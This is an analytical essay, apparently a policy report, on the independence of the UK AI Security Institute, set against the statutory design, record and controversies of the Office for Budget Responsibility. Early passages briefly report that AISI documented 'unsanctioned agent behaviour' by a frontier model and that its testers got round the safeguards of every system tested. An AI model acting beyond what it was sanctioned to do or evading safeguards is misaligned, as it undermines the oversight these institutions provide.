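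10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* reports that AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies. An independent office would normally expect to decide whether to take on such extra work. Under the third principle, AISI already qualifies as "independent" if the word means independent of developers. Other governments may take it to mean independent of the British government as well, especially if AISI is to test models on their behalf.

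Downing Street also pointed to £500 million in the Budget, which covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing. This presumably includes the additional £120 million for AISI.

None of this obliges a developer to do anything. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that Narayan's October speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The November announcements included some dates, but companies could still refuse AISI a model. AISI's closeness to the prime minister got it attention and a quick response. Within two days of its letter the government had a new cabinet committee and a diplomatic plan, though Burnham had promised in September to make AI central to the G20 presidency and must have been preparing some of this already.

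### Who decides what AISI publishes

The letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. AISI had addressed it to him rather than to Parliament, and he could have kept it private. The timing suggests that AISI's leaders expected him to use it, since they wrote the day before he was due to appear before the Liaison Committee. They may have written it for that purpose.

The warning also suited the Prime Minister, because it strengthened the case for a policy he had already announced and criticised the direction of an industry rather than anything his government had done. The letter therefore shows how quickly a warning can get from AISI to the public when it is useful to the government, but we can't infer from it what would happen if AISI found, say, that a chatbot ministers had just bought for public services was easy to turn against its users.

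There appears to be no public case of ministers delaying or withholding an AISI finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because AISI has good reason to keep a lot secret. There is better evidence that AISI will publish things that embarrass companies. Before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, AISI published a blog post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, even though the government has a partnership with Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in revenge, since it excluded every organisation outside the United States. But as long as access is voluntary, a developer could retaliate by withholding a model.

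Ministers can also influence how the public hears about a finding without suppressing it. In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models and gave combined results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The government's announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, began its account of the findings by saying that safeguards were improving. It then mentioned that AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they had tried. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that AISI was "highly uncertain", but Downing Street left those words out of its press release. The difference in both cases was one of emphasis, since readers could check the originals.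 The department also promised that the trends report would become a regular publication, whereas the OBR has a legal duty to publish.

The United States government, unlike Britain's, did stop its testers from publishing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, is a unit inside the Commerce Department. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect. The article relies on unnamed people, and the White House's response did not address the instruction. CAISI continued testing but shared its results only within government. According to Politico, Cairncross's office later asked the companies to keep their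 new models from AISI.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in July that AISI had more influence than CAISI partly because of its close links across government, including Jade Leung's role as the prime minister's adviser. CAISI had little say when the White House decided to restrict Anthropic's models. Its experience does not show that a testing body should keep its distance from political leaders, because it had the disadvantages of being inside government without much of the influence. AISI has that influence for now, but Burnham or a successor could, without asking Parliament, tell it to stop publishing, as American officials told CAISI.

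## How the Office for Budget Responsibility is built

Until 2010 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, produced the economic and fiscal forecasts behind each Budget, and its minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, approved them. The Chancellor also set the government's targets for borrowing and debt. A forecast of faster growth implies higher tax revenues, so a Chancellor who was about to miss a target could use a more optimistic forecast instead of raising taxes or cutting spending. According to the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, the Treasury's forecasts were consistently too optimistic. Andy King, who later helped to lead the OBR, has described its forecasts as a guard against "politically motivated wishful thinking".

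Optimism doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since honest forecasters can be too hopeful. But people outside the Treasury had no good way to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one, which was itself a problem for a government that needed lenders to believe its figures.

### The interim office of 2010

The Conservatives promised an independent forecaster in their 2010 manifesto, and George Osborne set one up when he became Chancellor that year. At first it had no Act of Parliament behind it. It worked inside the Treasury, which supplied most of its first staff, as Walsh (2021) points out in *How independent is the OBR, and why does it matter?* Its first chief of staff, Tom Josephs, had spent the previous ten years at the Treasury.

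Legally, a minister could close this interim office as easily as a minister can close AISI today. Its position was more awkward than AISI's in one respect. It had to judge the plans of the department that lent it rooms and staff, so it was natural to doubt how freely it could do so.

Osborne gave up some control over appointments by letting the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, veto his choice of the OBR's leaders. He said he wanted "there to be absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body", as the committee recalled in *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The veto was in use before it became law, so a Chancellor can hand over some power without a statute, although his successors can take it back.

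The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* reduced that risk by making the power harder to take back. It became law on 22 March 2011, and the OBR became a legal body on 4 April. The Act also repealed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which Parliament had passed only the year before, so those involved must have known that a later Parliament could repeal this one too.

### What the Act requires and forbids

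The OBR's core duty is "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". As part of this duty, the Act requires it to forecast the economy and the public finances at least twice in each financial year. At least once a year it must also judge whether the government is meeting its main fiscal target, analyse whether the public finances are sustainable, and assess how accurate its own earlier forecasts were. That last requirement, which it most recently met with its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), means the OBR must publish evidence of its own errors. Every report must explain the main assumptions and risks.

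Section 5 gives the OBR "complete discretion" in how it performs its duty, provided it acts objectively, transparently and impartially. These requirements protect the OBR but also restrict it, because slanting a forecast would break the law whether the aim was to please a Chancellor or to embarrass one. The Treasury can issue guidance, including on when forecasts are due, but the Act forbids it to tell the OBR what methods to use.

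The OBR must take the government's policies into account and may not consider what any alternative policies would do. It can report that the Chancellor's plans will miss a target, but it can't work out whether a different tax would meet it. Nor can it cost an opposition party's manifesto, although its Dutch counterpart does this, according to the OBR's website. This limit makes the OBR less useful to voters than it could be, but it probably also makes it tolerable to ministers, who have to face unwelcome figures but not advice on what to do about them.

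Section 9 gives the OBR a right of access, at any reasonable time, to all the government information it reasonably needs. It can also demand an explanation from whoever holds that information. A department that withheld figures without a legal reason would be breaking the law. The right covers only information that ministers and departments hold, so the OBR cannot use it to get information from a private company. Other laws can also restrict the right. For example, the OBR does not ask the tax authority for information that would identify a taxpayer.

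The OBR must publish each report, lay it before Parliament and send a copy to the Treasury. Nothing in the Act allows a minister to hold a report back, but the Chancellor chooses the dates of the forecasts, and the OBR does not update its forecasts between those dates. The OBR sets the timetable for its other publications.

Because the Chancellor controlled the dates of forecasts, Kwasi Kwarteng was able to announce large tax cuts in September 2022 without asking for one. Parliament closed this gap in 2024 with an amendment known as the fiscal lock. If a minister plans to announce measures in the Commons that would cost or save at least 1% of national income in any one year, the Treasury must first ask the OBR for a forecast. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must alert the Treasury Committee and publish its own estimate of the cost. The lock excludes emergency measures that will last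 less than two years, but the OBR can still act if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency.

### Who appoints and dismisses its leaders

The three-member Budget Responsibility Committee leads the OBR. The Act requires the members to make the forecasts and yearly assessments themselves, without delegating that responsibility to staff. The Chancellor appoints the chair, and appoints the other two after consulting the chair. All three need relevant knowledge or experience, and the Treasury Committee must consent to their appointment. Members serve five-year terms and can serve no more than two.

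The Chancellor can dismiss a member only on grounds that the Act lists, such as misconduct, bankruptcy or a long absence from meetings. One ground, being "otherwise unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job, is vague enough that a Chancellor could try to use it to remove someone for inconvenient forecasts. But dismissal also requires the consent of the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. According to the Institute for Government, the committee has no such veto over any other appointment.

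The Treasury Committee can veto a candidate for chair, but the Treasury advertises the job, interviews the candidates and decides when to put a name forward. In 2026 it was slow to do so. The previous chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December 2025 after the OBR accidentally released a report early. The Treasury did not begin recruiting until 20 February 2026 (HM Treasury, *Treasury launches recruitment campaign for Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility*). The committee consented to Jonathan Haskel's appointment in July, when the post had been empty for more than seven months.

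The Treasury Committee complained that the nomination alone had taken over six months, and warned that a future committee might ignore a request from the Treasury to hurry. The OBR could still work, because under the Act a vacancy does not invalidate anything it does. The two remaining members, Josephs and David Miles, led it jointly and produced the March 2026 forecast. A longer delay or a second vacancy would have been more serious. The Act sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

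### Agreements and checks outside the Act

Three other documents govern much of how the OBR works. The Treasury writes the first, the *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), which contains the fiscal targets and the guidance to the OBR. A new version takes effect only when the House of Commons approves it, and the Treasury must publish any change to the guidance in draft at least 28 days before putting it to Parliament. The charter confirms that the OBR decides its own methods, judgements and research, and the content of its reports. It also forbids the OBR to comment on whether government policies are good.

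The framework document deals with management, accounts and the OBR's relations with the Treasury and Parliament. The first version, by HM Treasury and OBR (2011), stated that it conveyed no legal powers. The current version dates from March 2019. The third document is a memorandum of understanding between the OBR, the Treasury, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, last updated in November 2023. It sets out how they share information and who does what before a Budget. It also normally entitles the OBR to ten weeks' notice of a forecast.

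The OBR also publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers, their private offices and their political advisers. MPs and journalists can ask about the contacts it lists, and an adviser who rings to complain about a forecast knows that the call may appear in it. The log can't show what anyone said in a meeting, though, and it is reliable only if the OBR records contacts honestly.

The OBR has two posts for part-time non-executive members, who must assess each year whether it has been objective, transparent and impartial. The OBR nominates them and the Chancellor appoints them, without needing the Treasury Committee's consent. Sarah Hogg, who holds one of the posts, chairs the board that oversees the OBR's management. Susan Rice held the other post until her term ended in June 2026.

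At least once every five years, the non-executives must also appoint an outside expert to review the OBR's reports. Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch forecasting bureau, carried out the third review. It ran from May 2024 to February 2025, according to *Office for Budget Responsibility* (Rigby, 2025). The OBR has to publish each review, which makes it hard to suppress a critical one.

Van Geest recommended that the OBR should always know its budget at least three years ahead, so that a Chancellor could not threaten to cut it after a bad forecast. The Treasury has now written this into the charter. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives the budget as £6.372 million a year until March 2028, with no increase for inflation. The OBR spent £5.99 million in 2025–26 and employed 55 staff at the end of that year. AISI has roughly ten times as much money.

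The charter says that the OBR's budget should reach three years into the future "at any given time", but when the OBR published those figures in June 2026, its settlement had less than two years to run. Unless the Treasury has extended the settlement since, the OBR has less certainty about its funding than the charter promises.

### The forecast of October 2026

The foreword to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) dates each step in the forecast that accompanied the October Budget.

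| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The OBR gives the incoming Chancellor an assessment of the outlook |
| 31 July | The government announces the Budget date |
| 8 September | The OBR completes its economic forecast, leaving out new policies |
| 18 September | The OBR completes the matching forecast for the public finances and sends both to the Chancellor |
| 25 September | The Treasury sends a provisional list of Budget measures |
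| 2 October | The OBR sends a first estimate of their effects |
| 9 October | The Treasury settles the measures that could affect the economy |
| 16 October | The OBR sends its final economic forecast |
| 20 October | The OBR sends a near-final forecast for the public finances, and the Treasury makes its last decisions |
| 22 October | The OBR sends the finished forecast and a near-final draft of its report |
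| 26 October | The OBR gives the government advance sight of the final report |
| 28 October | The Chancellor presents the Budget and the OBR's report comes out |

The Chancellor therefore saw the forecast several times before the public did. This early access is needed because a Chancellor can't decide how much to tax and spend without knowing how much money there is likely to be. After seeing the September forecast, the Chancellor could change the Budget to improve the result, by raising a tax for example, but could not change the OBR's view of how fast the economy would grow or how much the tax would raise. The OBR can ask the Treasury to comment on a draft, but doesn't have to. If the government still disagrees, it can reject the forecast and explain its reasons to Parliament.

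The OBR examines the cost of each measure separately. The department responsible writes a note estimating how much the measure will raise or cost each year, and the OBR questions the assumptions, especially about how people will change their behaviour to avoid a tax. The two sides revise the note until the OBR can certify the estimate as "reasonable and central", or until they accept that they disagree. In October the government made small changes to one measure after the deadline. The OBR did not object to the method, but it refused to certify the figure. It used the government's estimate for the time being and told readers so.

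The Treasury also asked for more time to make decisions after the OBR had finished its first forecast, and to see only one version of that forecast instead of several interim ones. The OBR agreed to both, reasoning that a longer gap would also give it more time to examine the Budget measures. It will review the change before the next forecast.

The longer gap made the economic forecast less current. It relied on market prices up to 19 August, ten weeks before publication, and oil and gas futures prices had risen further by the time the OBR finished its report. In 2025 the OBR published the dates of its timetable in September, as its *November 2025 forecast timetable* (2025) shows, but in 2026 it held back the details until Budget day, according to its *Autumn 2026 forecast date announced* (2026). It may have wanted to avoid a repeat of the press speculation that surrounded its 2025 forecast.

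The OBR's three leaders wrote in October that they had received all the information they asked for and had come under no pressure to change their conclusions. This is their own account, so it isn't independent proof. But it is more credible than it would be if a minister could dismiss them at will, because all three can contradict a Chancellor knowing that the Chancellor alone cannot dismiss them.

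### Ministers set the targets and the OBR judges them

The Chancellor sets the targets for borrowing and debt in the charter, the Commons approves them, and the OBR judges whether the government is likely to meet them. The current main target is for tax and other revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The government also aims for debt to be falling as a share of the economy by the same year, on a broad measure that subtracts some of the state's financial assets. Welfare spending has a separate cap.

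In October the OBR judged that the government would meet the first target with £15 billion to spare and the second with £24 billion. These margins are small compared with government revenue and spending, which will each exceed £1.5 trillion a year by the end of the forecast, and borrowing is the difference between the two. The OBR estimated that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates could add £16 billion to the cost of government debt, more than the margin on the main target. The OBR's independence keeps politicians from skewing the forecast, but it can't make the forecast precise enough for ministers and markets to rely on it as heavily as they do.

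Ministers can also choose a target that is easy to meet. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework* (2026) pointed out that the deadline for the debt target is always three years away. A government can therefore meet the target by promising spending cuts or tax rises that it never carries out. The OBR can warn of the risk but must base its forecast on stated policy, so a promise that nobody believes can still count towards the target.

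The law gives the public some protection when ministers want to change the arrangement. In late 2025 Rachel Reeves, then the Chancellor, decided that the OBR should judge the targets once a year instead of twice. The Treasury Committee's letter to her, *Changes to OBR legislation* (2026), pointed out that both the Act and the charter still required two assessments. Two weeks later the government cited advice from the International Monetary Fund and told Parliament that a finance bill would amend the Act, as UK Parliament's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) records. Reeves got the change she wanted, but it required a vote in Parliament.

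Walsh argues that the OBR is independent only in answering "a strict set of questions" that the Treasury has chosen about itself. This criticism is largely right about the targets but less fair to the OBR's work as a whole, because its core duty is broad and it can begin its own research. In July 2025, for instance, it published estimates of what climate change and pensions could cost the state, some of which were unwelcome to the Treasury.

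The OBR produces the government's official forecasts. The Treasury Committee found only two other countries, Belgium and the Netherlands, where a similar body does this. Many other fiscal watchdogs publish rival forecasts, which a finance minister can ignore. A British Chancellor can also reject the OBR's forecast, but would then have to base the Budget on different figures and defend them in Parliament.

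### Where the OBR still depends on the Treasury

Funding is the weakest part of the OBR's legal protection. Under the Act, the Treasury pays the OBR whatever "the Treasury considers appropriate" and sets the conditions. The promise of a three-year budget is in the charter, and a Chancellor could ask the Commons to approve a new charter without it. The OBR also buys its personnel, finance and payroll services from the Treasury and uses the Treasury's computer network. Since the early release of 2025, the OBR has published its main reports on the government's website, and the Treasury handled publication in March 2026.

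The OBR also lacks the staff to forecast every tax and benefit. Officials in the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions run many of the detailed forecasts, using economic assumptions that the OBR gives them, and the OBR then challenges the results. An official who wanted to mislead the OBR might succeed for a while, since he would know more about his own tax than anyone there. The OBR's right to demand explanations helps only if its staff know what to ask.

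The OBR and the Treasury also jointly maintain the OBR's main model of the economy, which it inherited from the Treasury. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the Office for Budget Responsibility and HM Treasury* (2025) allows each to run the shared models on its own and build private extensions. It doesn't give the OBR immediate access to a Treasury system that simulates how tax changes affect individual households, and the OBR has to ask to use the part that estimates how those changes affect work.

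It is hard to say how much this matters. Walsh thinks sharing staff and models makes the OBR's answers more political than the public realises. The OBR replies that the judgements matter more than the model, and that only its three leaders make them. Both could be true, since people who trained in the same department and use the same equations may share blind spots even if nobody pressures them. Walsh also objected that the OBR had to ask the Chancellor for money each year, but the longer budget has since partly resolved that complaint.

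Parliament could have put the OBR further from ministers, as it did with the National Audit Office in the same Act. The National Audit Office audits government spending. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove him or her. The prime minister needs the agreement of the MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee before proposing a candidate. The office submits its budget to a statutory commission rather than to the Treasury.

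The difference probably arises because auditors mostly examine money the government has already spent, whereas the OBR needs to see a Budget while ministers are still arguing about it. According to Walsh, reviewers from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggested in 2020 that the Treasury would trust the OBR less if the OBR were more independent. She takes this as an admission that the OBR's independence is limited. It is also a practical reason for the limits, because a Treasury that distrusted the OBR could fully comply with section 9 and still make every forecast slower and worse.

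## What the budget office's independence has achieved and withstood

The case for creating the OBR rested on the hope that lenders would believe its forecasts and that those forecasts would be less optimistic than the Treasury's. There is now some evidence on both points. Since 2022 the OBR has also faced a Chancellor who bypassed it, a serious security failure, the loss of its chair and a campaign against its influence.

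### Borrowing costs

In *The OBR*, the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that works on living standards, estimates that lenders' trust in fiscal rules and an independent body to monitor them saves the British government between £37 billion and £55 billion a year (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026). Academic studies that compare many countries suggest that this arrangement lowers the interest rate a government pays by an average of 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The think tank applied those percentages to Britain's entire government debt, which the figures imply was about £3.1 trillion.

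The direction of the effect is plausible, but the sum does not measure what the OBR is worth. The studies look at fiscal rules and watchdogs together, and Britain had fiscal rules for more than a decade before it had the OBR. Countries that set up a watchdog may already have meant to borrow carefully, in which case lenders would have charged them less anyway. The government also fixes the rate on most of its bonds when it sells them, so a lower rate reaches the whole debt only as new bonds replace maturing ones.

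Still, the OBR costs so little that the argument holds even if it produced only a small fraction of the estimated saving. If it accounted for only 1% of the lower figure, the saving would be £370 million a year, nearly sixty times its budget.

Curtice and colleagues also cite an OECD index on which the OBR scores 3.08 out of 4, against an average of 1.79. But the index mostly grades watchdogs on their design and communication, so it is little help in judging whether they have changed what governments do.

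### Forecast errors before and after 2010

In the early years of Britain's fiscal rules, observers suspected the Treasury of choosing the borrowing figure it wanted and then adjusting the forecast to produce it. The Resolution Foundation cites a 2007 analysis from the Institute for Fiscal Studies for this view. Robert Chote, lead author of that analysis, became the OBR's first permanent chair in 2010.

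Richard Hughes, who succeeded Chote, had his staff compare the OBR's forecasting record from 2010 to 2023 with the Treasury's earlier record. He gave MPs the results in February, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury in the first three years of each forecast, but less accurate in years four and five. Among official forecasters in Europe, only Belgium's had done better at predicting economic growth a year ahead.

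The poor result for the later years matters because British political debate focuses so much on them. Hughes gave three reasons for the poor result. The OBR kept expecting productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, to grow faster than it did. It also had to forecast through the pandemic and the energy crisis, and the Treasury's record contains fewer shocks of that size. And governments spent more on public services than they had said they would.

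Chote added that errors of this last kind are partly a result of the OBR's remit. Parliament told it to forecast on the basis of current policy, so borrowing exceeds the forecast when ministers later raise their spending plans. He called this "a feature and not a bug". That defence is fair up to a point, but Hughes conceded that people often understood perfectly well why departments would overspend. The OBR has since gained an explicit right to replace the government's spending plans with a more realistic figure.

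The productivity forecasts are harder to excuse. Nobody has suggested that a Chancellor asked for them, yet for years they made the public finances look healthier than they were. In November 2025 the OBR cut its estimate of underlying productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1.0%. It also acknowledged in its annual report that its forecasts for 2023–24 had overestimated growth and underestimated inflation, and so had badly underestimated borrowing. Independence removed the motive for wishful thinking, but the OBR was still too optimistic, an error outside economists largely shared.

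The OBR itself made the comparison with the Treasury, and it chooses which of its forecasts to test. For its five-year test of 2024–25, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026) used a scenario from July 2020 instead of the official forecast from March 2020, on the grounds that the March forecast came before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. The choice is sensible, but it probably flatters the OBR's record. The OBR explained it openly, so readers can at least see what it did and object.

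### The mini-budget of September 2022

On 23 September 2022 the new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year. The OBR had offered to prepare a forecast, but he did not ask for one. The following Monday the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. Within days the interest rate on thirty-year government bonds had risen by more than a percentage point, and the Bank of England had to start buying bonds to stop the collapse in their price from spreading through the pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned six days later.

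The Resolution Foundation thinks this experience strongly supports the case for an independent forecaster, and it is what one would expect if lenders cared about the OBR. But too much happened at once to say how much of the damage came from the missing forecast. The government had announced very large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, on top of a costly promise to hold down energy bills. Interest rates were rising around the world, and the Bank had announced the day before that it would begin selling some of its government bonds. Many pension funds had invested borrowed money, and when bond prices fell they had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Kwarteng had also just dismissed the Treasury's most senior official.

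Publishing a forecast might not have calmed lenders either. It would presumably have shown heavy borrowing for years ahead, which might have led them to sell their bonds. A forecast would more likely have helped earlier, in private, by showing Kwarteng figures he would have been reluctant to publish. It is also hard to tell how much the OBR's return contributed to the recovery, because the next Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts and brought back the OBR within the same few weeks. Hughes recalled that his staff had to write that November's report so quickly that it was only 60 pages long.

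Labour had promised to prevent a repeat of the episode, and in September 2024, two months after it won power, Parliament passed the Budget Responsibility Act, which created the fiscal lock. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have been well above its threshold, though the lock would have exposed their cost but not stopped him.

The OBR also became more open about its work. In October 2022, on the advice of its non-executive members, it began publishing the dates on which it would send each version of a forecast to the Treasury, according to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026). This was meant to reassure people that the proper process was under way. By 2025, commentators were also using the dates to speculate about how much money the Chancellor had left.

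### The early release of November 2025

On 26 November 2025 Reuters began reporting the contents of the Budget 53 minutes before Rachel Reeves stood up to deliver it. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook*, which describes every measure and its cost, was already online.

The report became accessible without any hacking, after a web developer uploaded it that morning to a part of the OBR's website that everyone involved thought was private. The site used an add-on called Download Monitor, which can hold back a file until a set time. But somebody had switched on an option, probably by January 2023, that let readers open documents in their browsers and also exposed each file's real address. The address was easy to guess because it followed the same pattern as the previous report's, with the month changed.

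*Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), a review by the National Cyber Security Centre, counted 534 requests for the OBR's report before the file existed, starting the previous afternoon. Of these, 520 seem to have come from an automated program that tried the address about once a minute for hours at a stretch. It succeeded at 11.35. Staff struggled to take the report down because so many people were visiting the site, and copies remained on the servers of Cloudflare, a company with which the OBR had no direct contract.

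The OBR's non-executives, Sarah Hogg and Susan Rice, investigated the leak within days, with help from a former head of the NCSC. They called it the worst failure in the OBR's history and held its leadership "over the years" responsible, in a passage a minister read to MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). Hughes resigned the day their report came out. He wrote that he wanted to help the OBR "quickly move on from this regrettable incident" (City AM, *OBR chair Richard Hughes resigns after leak ‘inflicted heavy damage’ on watchdog*).

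Hughes left during a separate row over the forecasts. Three days earlier he had written to the Treasury Committee, with the Treasury's agreement, setting out how much room successive OBR drafts had given Reeves against her targets. Reeves was soon denying that she had lied about the forecasts. Hughes presented the resignation as his own decision and repeated to MPs in February that the error was his responsibility, though the timing invites suspicion. The rules that protect an OBR chair from dismissal exist to protect unwelcome forecasts and were never likely to keep someone in office after a mistake like this.

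The NCSC's review, which came out that month, agreed with the non-executives about the cause and found no sign of inside help. It had records that they had lacked, and found at least 24,701 early downloads where they had counted 43. The larger number makes the breach sound worse than it was, since all but 13 of the successful attempts came after news organisations had started reporting the contents. The review also found, more worryingly, that the same flaw had let people open the March 2025 report early 16 times. Reuters has said publicly that it was among them. It sent out alerts while the Chancellor was still speaking, and apparently nobody at the OBR or the Treasury noticed. The NCSC could not check earlier forecasts because the website's records went back only twelve months.

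The OBR's small size largely explains this. It had 52 permanent staff, six of whom handled strategy, operations and communications, according to Coast FM's *OBR chief Richard Hughes resigns after budget leak investigation*. It had no IT department. An American company hosted its website, and the OBR had to ask that company for the records showing how many people had read the report. The staff followed the same publishing routine each time, and as long as nothing visibly went wrong they had little reason to check how it worked. Curtice and colleagues suggest giving the OBR a chief executive to run the organisation, so that the three economists who lead it could concentrate on forecasting.

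The OBR's small size does not fully explain its leak, because the Treasury, which had far more staff, also lost a secret. Two weeks before the Budget, somebody inside government told the *Financial Times* that Reeves had dropped a plan to raise income tax. This happened even though the Treasury restricted who could see what and used code names for its most sensitive measures. Investigators interviewed more than sixty people and never found the source. That leak was not easy to fix, unlike the OBR's, which came from a website setting.

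The fix made the OBR a little more dependent on government. The NCSC considered several ways for the OBR to keep publishing its own forecasts. It judged some too risky and thought the others would probably need a larger IT team than the OBR had. It therefore recommended GOV.UK, the government's website, but did not consider the effect on the OBR's independence. The Treasury says that publishing on the OBR's behalf gives it no extra information, which is true because it already sees the forecast days beforehand. A Treasury that controlled publication could in principle hold a report back, but everyone knows when a Budget forecast is due, and the OBR must also lay it before Parliament.

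### The months without a chair

Hughes's post stood empty until July 2026, and the Treasury's slowness in filling it annoyed MPs of both main parties. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), taken in June, John Grady, a Labour member, argued that a long vacancy failed to respect Parliament's intention, because the 2011 Act says the office "is" to consist of a chair and two others. A Treasury official replied that the Act provides for vacancies.

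The official was right about the law, but Grady had found a weakness. The provision that keeps the OBR working when it loses a leader also makes it easy for the Treasury to be slow in finding a replacement. Torsten Bell, the minister who gave evidence, explained the delay by saying that no chair had resigned before and that the Treasury had followed its normal process once it advertised the job. Nothing suggests that the Treasury was trying to weaken the OBR.

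The nominee's background also suggested independence from the Chancellor. Markson (2026) reported on 24 June, in *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair*, that Reeves had chosen Jonathan Haskel, an economist who had spent six years on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates and had also been on the board of the statistics authority. MPs had waited more than six months for a name, and then had to rush the only part of the process that was theirs. They questioned him on 15 July and confirmed him the next day. According to UK Parliament, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, thanked him for completing its questionnaire "at pace" and said that he would normally have had longer.

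On 9 July the Chancellor also nominated David Miles for another term, the OBR announced. He had been jointly running the office while his reappointment depended partly on the minister whose plans he was judging. There is no sign that this affected his work, but it is a drawback of terms that a Chancellor can renew.

### The charge of excessive power

By the time the OBR lost its chair, some politicians had come to see it as an obstacle. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, then a Labour backbencher and now First Secretary of State, attacked the "fiscal straitjacket" on the government in a *New Statesman* article. She has called the OBR an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition". She made much the same objection to regulators and quangos in general in her speech to business leaders this November.

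The OBR's formal powers give the charge little support. Chote told MPs that 42 of the roughly 55 fiscal watchdogs around the world recommend policies to their governments, but the OBR does not. Only one of the 55 can hold up a budget, and it is not the OBR. Bell said the real constraint on ministers was the size of the debt and the cost of servicing it, which had risen by 2% of national income.

John Glen, a former Treasury minister, thought this missed the point. He suggested that although a Chancellor may be free to reject the OBR's figures, doing so has become virtually impossible in practice. He is probably right. Since 2022, any Chancellor who tried would immediately be compared with Kwarteng. The OBR's power therefore comes from its credibility, and a government can hardly gain the cheaper borrowing this brings without also losing some freedom. A Chancellor can, however, leave a wider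 margin against the targets, so that a small change in the forecast does not force a change in policy.

The OBR is also easy to blame because it does three jobs that the Netherlands divides among three bodies, so it takes the complaints about all of them. Laura van Geest, the OBR's latest external reviewer, compared the two arrangements in May, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In the Netherlands, her old bureau forecasts the economy, the government forecasts the budget, and a separate council judges whether the budget keeps to the rules. People she interviewed for her review told her in private that the OBR was impartial, while the press wrote that it had left ministers no room to move.

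Chote defended the British arrangement on practical grounds. He said watchdogs that only check a government's forecast often have to fight for the information they need, whereas the OBR gets it because the Treasury cannot write a Budget without a forecast. On this account, the role that gives the OBR access to information also exposes it to blame.

### How far ahead to look

Other critics object that the OBR's forecasts stop after five years. A new railway or a better school costs money immediately but may not make the economy more productive for a decade, so a government that invests can look extravagant. The OBR counts such benefits only if it expects a policy to change the economy's potential output by at least 0.1% by the final year of the forecast.

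Douglas Elmendorf, who ran the Congressional Budget Office, the American equivalent, supported longer forecasts. He told the same hearing that American forecasts run for ten years, and that many policies have effects in the second five years that they do not have in the first. A longer forecast can capture the delayed effects of tax cuts on investment and the growing damage from extra debt as interest accumulates, as well as the benefits of spending. Van Geest saw some advantage in a longer forecast but doubted that anyone could estimate with much precision how education or infrastructure affects productivity. She thought a government should invest in schools if it wants better schools, not to raise a growth forecast by half a point.

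The OBR's record supports her caution. If its forecasts were less accurate than the Treasury's in years four and five, there is little reason to expect accurate forecasts for years six to ten. A minister who wanted to spend more would still have new, favourable forecasts to quote.

### The replies from Parliament

Two parliamentary committees examined the OBR in 2026, and both supported it. In April, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee strongly backed the OBR's independence and its role in holding ministers accountable. It found fault instead with the fiscal rules that ministers write, above all the debt target, whose deadline keeps moving back.

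The Treasury Committee followed on 23 September with a blunter defence. It thought that calls for reform often came from people who wanted to spend more, and rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position. In the committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), Hillier mocked the idea of the OBR as "a wielder of dark powers" and said that its forecasts mattered so much only because Chancellors chose to leave themselves very small margins. The committee's veto over the OBR's leaders gives it an unusual stake in the office, so it is not a neutral judge. But its members came from three parties and had heard from critics as well as admirers.

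The committee did make some concessions on the time horizon. It recommended an additional ten-year forecast that would have no bearing on the fiscal targets, which ought to limit the temptation to misuse it. It also asked for a parliamentary debate on the OBR's 50-year projections. Hughes had complained that the government's responses to these had shrunk from more than 100 pages to between 10 and 20.

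Van Geest worries most about underfunding, a threat neither inquiry had to deal with. She told MPs that sacking the head of a watchdog is "very visible", and that the surer way to destroy one is to give it too little money, so that its work gets worse and people stop trusting it. Her review had suggested that a Chancellor should have to tell the Treasury Committee before making a major cut. The OBR has not faced a deliberate cut of that kind, but its budget is frozen in cash terms until 2028, so rising prices will slowly reduce what it can afford.

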